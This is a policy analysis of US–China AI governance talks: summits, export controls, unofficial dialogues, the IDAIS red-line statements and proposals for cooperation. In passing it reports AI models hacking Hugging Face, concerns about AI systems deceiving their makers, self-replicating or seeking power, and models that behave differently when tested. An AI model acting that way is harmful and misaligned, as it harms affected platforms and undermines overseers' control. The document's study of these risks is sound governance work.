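The incident channel is the year's most practical result, and some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The September texts don't specify whether Washington would have to report such an attack to Beijing, or only one that reached Chinese computers. Each government can therefore decide whether to report an incident after it happens, when it has the most reason to keep quiet.

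### Trump's refusal of global rules

While his officials negotiated, Trump said repeatedly that he did not want international rules. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before he stood beside Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Xi then said publicly that AI must always remain under human control, which suggested that China was not content to leave things as they were, though it did not directly contradict Trump.

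On 29 September, four days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals. He said the United States was ahead of every other country and he wanted it to stay ahead, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that heavy regulation would mean losing "the race to China".

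Trump's remarks support the critics' warning about race rhetoric more directly than anything in the record supports their warning about chips, because he gave the US lead as his reason for refusing to cooperate. But he also called the idea that AI threatens humanity a "hoax". Someone who believes that has little reason to want international rules even without a rival, so the race may have been his motive or only his most convenient argument.

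### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

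On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

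Headlines about an agreement on "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave NBC that day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The phrase therefore does not refer to any known list of measures. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

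Bessent made the more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he insisted competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

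If Bessent described it accurately, the agreement goes well beyond Lima, because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But it raises the same problem of definition. He first spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions, and a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. A human could also be "involved" by approving a list of targets that a machine had drawn up. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the meeting.

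China has not clearly confirmed it either. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account by the official news agency Xinhua, says Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words about human control in Washington in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. He may have agreed to more in private, or Bessent may have turned a general phrase into a specific promise. Both governments published the nuclear commitment after Lima, so the military agreement from Shenzhen is less well documented than the statement it seems to extend.

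It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised session. Xinhua's account does not describe a separate session. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the session as scheduled for that month.

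### Did the controls stop the talks?

Official cooperation on AI took place after export controls began, so the strongest possible version of the critics' claim, that the controls make such cooperation impossible, is false.

| Date | Restrictions and other sources of friction | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | China cancels several military talks and suspends climate talks |
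| October 2022 | US imposes broad chip controls | Biden and Xi meet in Bali the next month |
| October 2023 | US tightens the controls | Biden and Xi agree to AI talks four weeks later |
| May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese goods | Officials discuss AI in Geneva on the same day |
| July 2024 | US continues arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends nuclear arms-control talks |
| November–December 2024 | US tightens the controls in December | Biden and Xi make the nuclear statement in November |
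| December 2025 | US agrees to allow H200 chip sales | No AI talks |
| May–June 2026 | US restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models in June | Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue in May |
| September 2026 | Chip controls remain in force | First session of the dialogue, then the Washington summit |
| November 2026 | US tightens the controls on 16 November | Trump and Xi meet on 19 November |

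Disputes over Taiwan interrupted talks twice, first before the chip controls existed and again in July 2024, when China suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks were separate from the AI channel but dealt with closely related dangers. The Lima statement followed four months later, so the dispute did not prevent all agreement on nuclear risk.

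Beijing, by contrast, kept meeting despite the dispute over chips, though it objected to American technology restrictions in Geneva and Lima and reportedly sought looser controls in Washington. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls, argues that even escalating them would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". He has been right so far on the narrow question of whether the two governments would keep talking.

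Taiwan may also help explain the calm of 2026. Shortly before the Washington summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that a White House review was still holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and that Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". The talks therefore continued under chip controls while Washington held back on arms sales to Taiwan, the issue that had interrupted them before. If Washington had approved the package in September, the AI dialogue might have ended, and the table would then make the chip controls look more harmful than they were.

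The critics can answer that the two governments kept talking but achieved little. Since 2023 they have produced one sentence on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, an incident channel without agreed rules, undefined guardrails, and a military agreement known only from one side's account. No publicly known agreement requires either country to stop building or deploying anything. On this view, the controls limited what the talks could achieve, for instance by making Chinese officials suspect that any American safety proposal was another attempt to hold China back.

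Other explanations fit the same results. Trump did not want binding rules with anyone. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing globally, which makes bold joint action very difficult. That competition would have existed without chip controls. New diplomatic channels also tend to begin with modest promises, and this one was only a few months old.

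These explanations are hard to separate because the controls have been in force for the entire history of official US–China talks on AI, so there are no similar talks without them to compare. Changes in the controls' severity help little. The dialogue revived five months after Trump agreed to allow H200 sales, which could suggest that loosening the controls encourages talks, but this was also five weeks after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. The United States tightened the controls in November, three days before a summit that officials had been planning for months, so any effect on China's willingness to cooperate would probably show up later.

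Some of the damage critics fear would also be hard to detect. When China suspended arms-control talks, it announced the decision and cited Taiwan as the reason. But a Chinese official who distrusts Washington because of the chip controls could attend every session of the AI dialogue and share less about what Chinese laboratories have found.

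## Unofficial talks and proposals for what to discuss

American and Chinese experts began regular talks about AI and security in October 2019, more than four years before their governments did. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings Track II and meetings between governments Track I. A scientist or retired official at a Track II meeting doesn't represent a government, and so can admit a worry or try out a compromise that a serving diplomat would first have to clear with superiors.

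### How an unofficial dialogue works

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy each supply a team for the talks that began in 2019. The teams meet in neutral countries, with private funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Xiao, Sun and colleagues report in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that the teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

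R. David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part in the talks for seven years, says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants look for ideas on which the two countries' policies could overlap, and governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Officials seldom have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study, he says, so they can take what is useful from the experts and ignore the rest.

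The teams found early that they lacked shared definitions, so each side wrote its own glossary of AI terms for the other to read. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), they published the first version in August 2024 and added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The work is slow but worth doing, because the promises of human control made in Lima and Shenzhen are vague.

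The Chinese side of these dialogues is less unofficial than the American side, since many of the Chinese participants work at state universities or government-backed institutes. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), wants an official dialogue partly because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. Without one, Chinese experts probably have less freedom to improvise than American ones.

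Expert talks also don't guarantee that officials will be ready. Experts had been comparing views for years by the time the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, yet Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, called that mismatched meeting "shambolic".

### Five meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) focus on catastrophic risk. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the series in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Each meeting produces a statement that participants sign.

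| Meeting | Main worry | What the statement asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of human control | An international process to coordinate on advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI systems with specific dangerous abilities | Five red lines, and registration of the largest models and training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that could arrive with little warning | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, and research on verification |
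| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their makers | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing before release, restricted access, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or act to "unduly increase its power and influence". No system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out a cyberattack on its own that causes serious financial losses. Systems also should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross one of these lines. The signatories included the head of Zhipu,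 despite his company's AGI ambitions.

Someone has to interpret words such as "unduly" and "serious" to decide whether a system has crossed a line, and no government has appointed anyone to do so. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, which suggests that current systems may already have the ability that the cyberattack line prohibits.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written in Venice, dealt with enforcement in more detail. Developers whose models pass an agreed capability level would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would check it. The statement also asked governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Governments could do this while still competing, so both opponents and supporters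 of chip controls could sign the statement.

The Shanghai statement was more urgent than earlier ones. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed most of the danger in the future, while the Shanghai statement warned that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The signatories included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Max Tegmark, two of the critics of the race, and a researcher from Anthropic, which supports the export controls.

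The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints in full, predicts that non-state actors with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It asks governments and developers to write a "legal compact" with thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. It also recommends removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data of models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall these models after release. Washington and Beijing can discuss criminals and terrorists more easily than their own laboratories, because neither government has to accuse the other, but a legally required delay would still bind companies in both countries.

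### Can anyone trace official agreements to these talks?

The scientists do reach officials, at least in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* says that they presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", and also presented the Shanghai statement to senior officials. In Venice they presented their proposals to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The account mentions no comparable session with senior American officials.

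*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN agency ITU, says that the statements "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". That does not mean they supplied any of the negotiated text, and similar wording is weak evidence that they did. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) says that AI should always remain "under human control", as Xi did in Washington and Shenzhen, but people who had never heard of IDAIS could easily have chosen the same words.

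Two results of the 2026 official talks match unofficial proposals more closely. In April the London scientists urged the United States and China to act together against non-state actors, and in May Bessent announced a plan to keep AI models away from such actors. Both followed Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do, which is enough to explain the resemblance. In September the governments announced a channel for AI incidents. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a leading Chinese participant in the Brookings dialogue, had proposed exploring ways for the two countries to communicate about such incidents. But Cold War hotlines were an obvious model, so officials may have come up with the idea on their own.

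Brookings makes the boldest claim of influence. Its *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that, over five years, its dialogue with Tsinghua laid the groundwork for the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. Brookings is judging its own work, and the US had already made its half of the commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund saying, a year before the Lima statement, that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command. The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing, where the commitment was new, but confirming that would take testimony from Chinese officials, and none has been published.

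The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023. The talks were private, so outsiders have no joint text to compare with later official texts.

Influence on laboratories is easier to see. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, with red lines and early warnings for dangers including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against them. Researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, which recommended combining red lines with early warnings. The overlap in people and ideas makes some influence likely, though AI companies elsewhere were already using similar frameworks.

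### What participants say about race rhetoric

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting brought up the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI thinks the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

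Xiao's explanation is that in a race, each side reads even the other's precautions as offensive moves, and a politician who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage. This happened to Senator Bernie Sanders in the spring of 2026, when he appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

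All of this is testimony from people involved, and nobody has measured the effect. Sacks reports a single remark by an unnamed person. Ng and Xiao work on cooperation between China and the West, so they see the obstacles firsthand but also have a professional interest in removing them. The attacks on Sanders are on the public record, but they show only that cooperation is politically risky in Washington, and distrust of the Chinese government could make it risky without any talk of a race.

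The rhetoric has not stopped the meetings. The IDAIS scientists signed their Shanghai statement the same week the Action Plan came out, and Xiao (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that unofficial talks have continued quietly despite the tension. Bessent himself announced plans for an official dialogue within weeks of his post. If the participants are right, the harm occurs mostly within each country, where advocates of caution lose arguments to colleagues who can cite statements from the other country, so attendance at the talks would not reveal it.

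### Proposals, from a shared laboratory to shared notes

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make the most ambitious proposal. They argue that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, which many Americans took as a reason to race harder, is a reason to cooperate. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly run, but if both runners are at the starting line, they should agree to call it off. They add that small gains are worth least when the two sides are level, because the rival can match them, and worth most to a side that is already pulling away.

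They suggest a joint AI laboratory with one American and one Chinese chief executive. The two countries would share control and tax revenue equally. If the laboratory stayed ahead of all others, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, and neither would need to know everything about the other's remaining projects.

The argument depends on the race being close, since a country with a large lead might do better to keep racing. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, although the gap in computing power was still wide. The argument therefore gives Americans a reason to call off the race only if they judge their lead by benchmark scores rather than computing power. The joint laboratory would also require the US government to share the technology that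 its export controls are meant to withhold.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) propose an "AI deal" that Trump could sign without giving up the competition with China. They think the export controls have slowed China but only postpone the day when it has very powerful AI, so the United States should use the time to make the deal. Washington would reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule, and the two countries would agree on guardrails to keep either side's systems from causing a catastrophe. Each could check on the other, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They model this on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. They also suggest that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source software, which would make everyone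 safer.

They were right that Trump's liking for deals could make one with Beijing possible. But he has since rejected international rules on AI, and their deal would need some. The reassurance would also be hard to give while some American supporters of chip controls hope for the opposite.

Most of the other proposals are more modest. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to use the official dialogue to explain how it identifies and reduces particular risks, without any negotiation. Chan would begin with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Xiao proposes exercises in which both countries rehearse responding to a case where one side's AI system malfunctions and the other mistakes the failure for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the Lima statement by going through nuclear systems step by step to find where AI adds danger.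 He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so the two countries would need to agree on which uses to forbid.

James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two countries are ready for anything like arms control, because they see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He thinks standards and guidelines are more realistic. That would rule out the Brundage and Werner deal for now, though sharing notes on testing might eventually produce some of the missing data.

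### Leaks and propaganda

The main objection to all such exchanges is that safety knowledge can also make AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Training a model on human ratings can teach it to respect freedom or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also be used to train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. If safety work leads a military to trust its AI more, the military may use it in more dangerous places.

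RAND therefore prefers to discuss how institutions manage risk: procedures for assessing it, definitions of red lines, incident reporting, and how to run a safety institute. The United States might learn from China on incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. The Cold War offers a precedent for going further. Washington shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, and RAND thinks earlier contact between experts helped make this possible. Washington refused to give Pakistan the same help, fearing that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

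This sorting would exclude some of what participants most want to discuss. Xiao's list includes technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wants experts to compare ways of confining powerful models and of testing systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. Better confinement does little to make a model more capable, so RAND's division between technical and non-technical topics looks too coarse here. Researchers connected with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting, divided the technical topics more finely in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They judged both shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI to be suitable for cooperation. A related 2025 study compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and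 found common concerns about the transparency and reliability of AI systems, which could be a starting point for dialogue.

Critics also worry that Beijing can use the meetings as propaganda, appearing responsible without giving anything up while Americans argue for slowing down. The statements are poorly suited to this because they call for audits, registration and limits on release that would also bind Chinese companies. But a government can praise a statement without adopting any of it, and Chinese officials' enthusiasm in 2024 did not commit them to anything.

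Former American officials answer the worry about leaks by pointing out that information flows both ways. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, says that talking is how Washington learns where Chinese AI is going. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.
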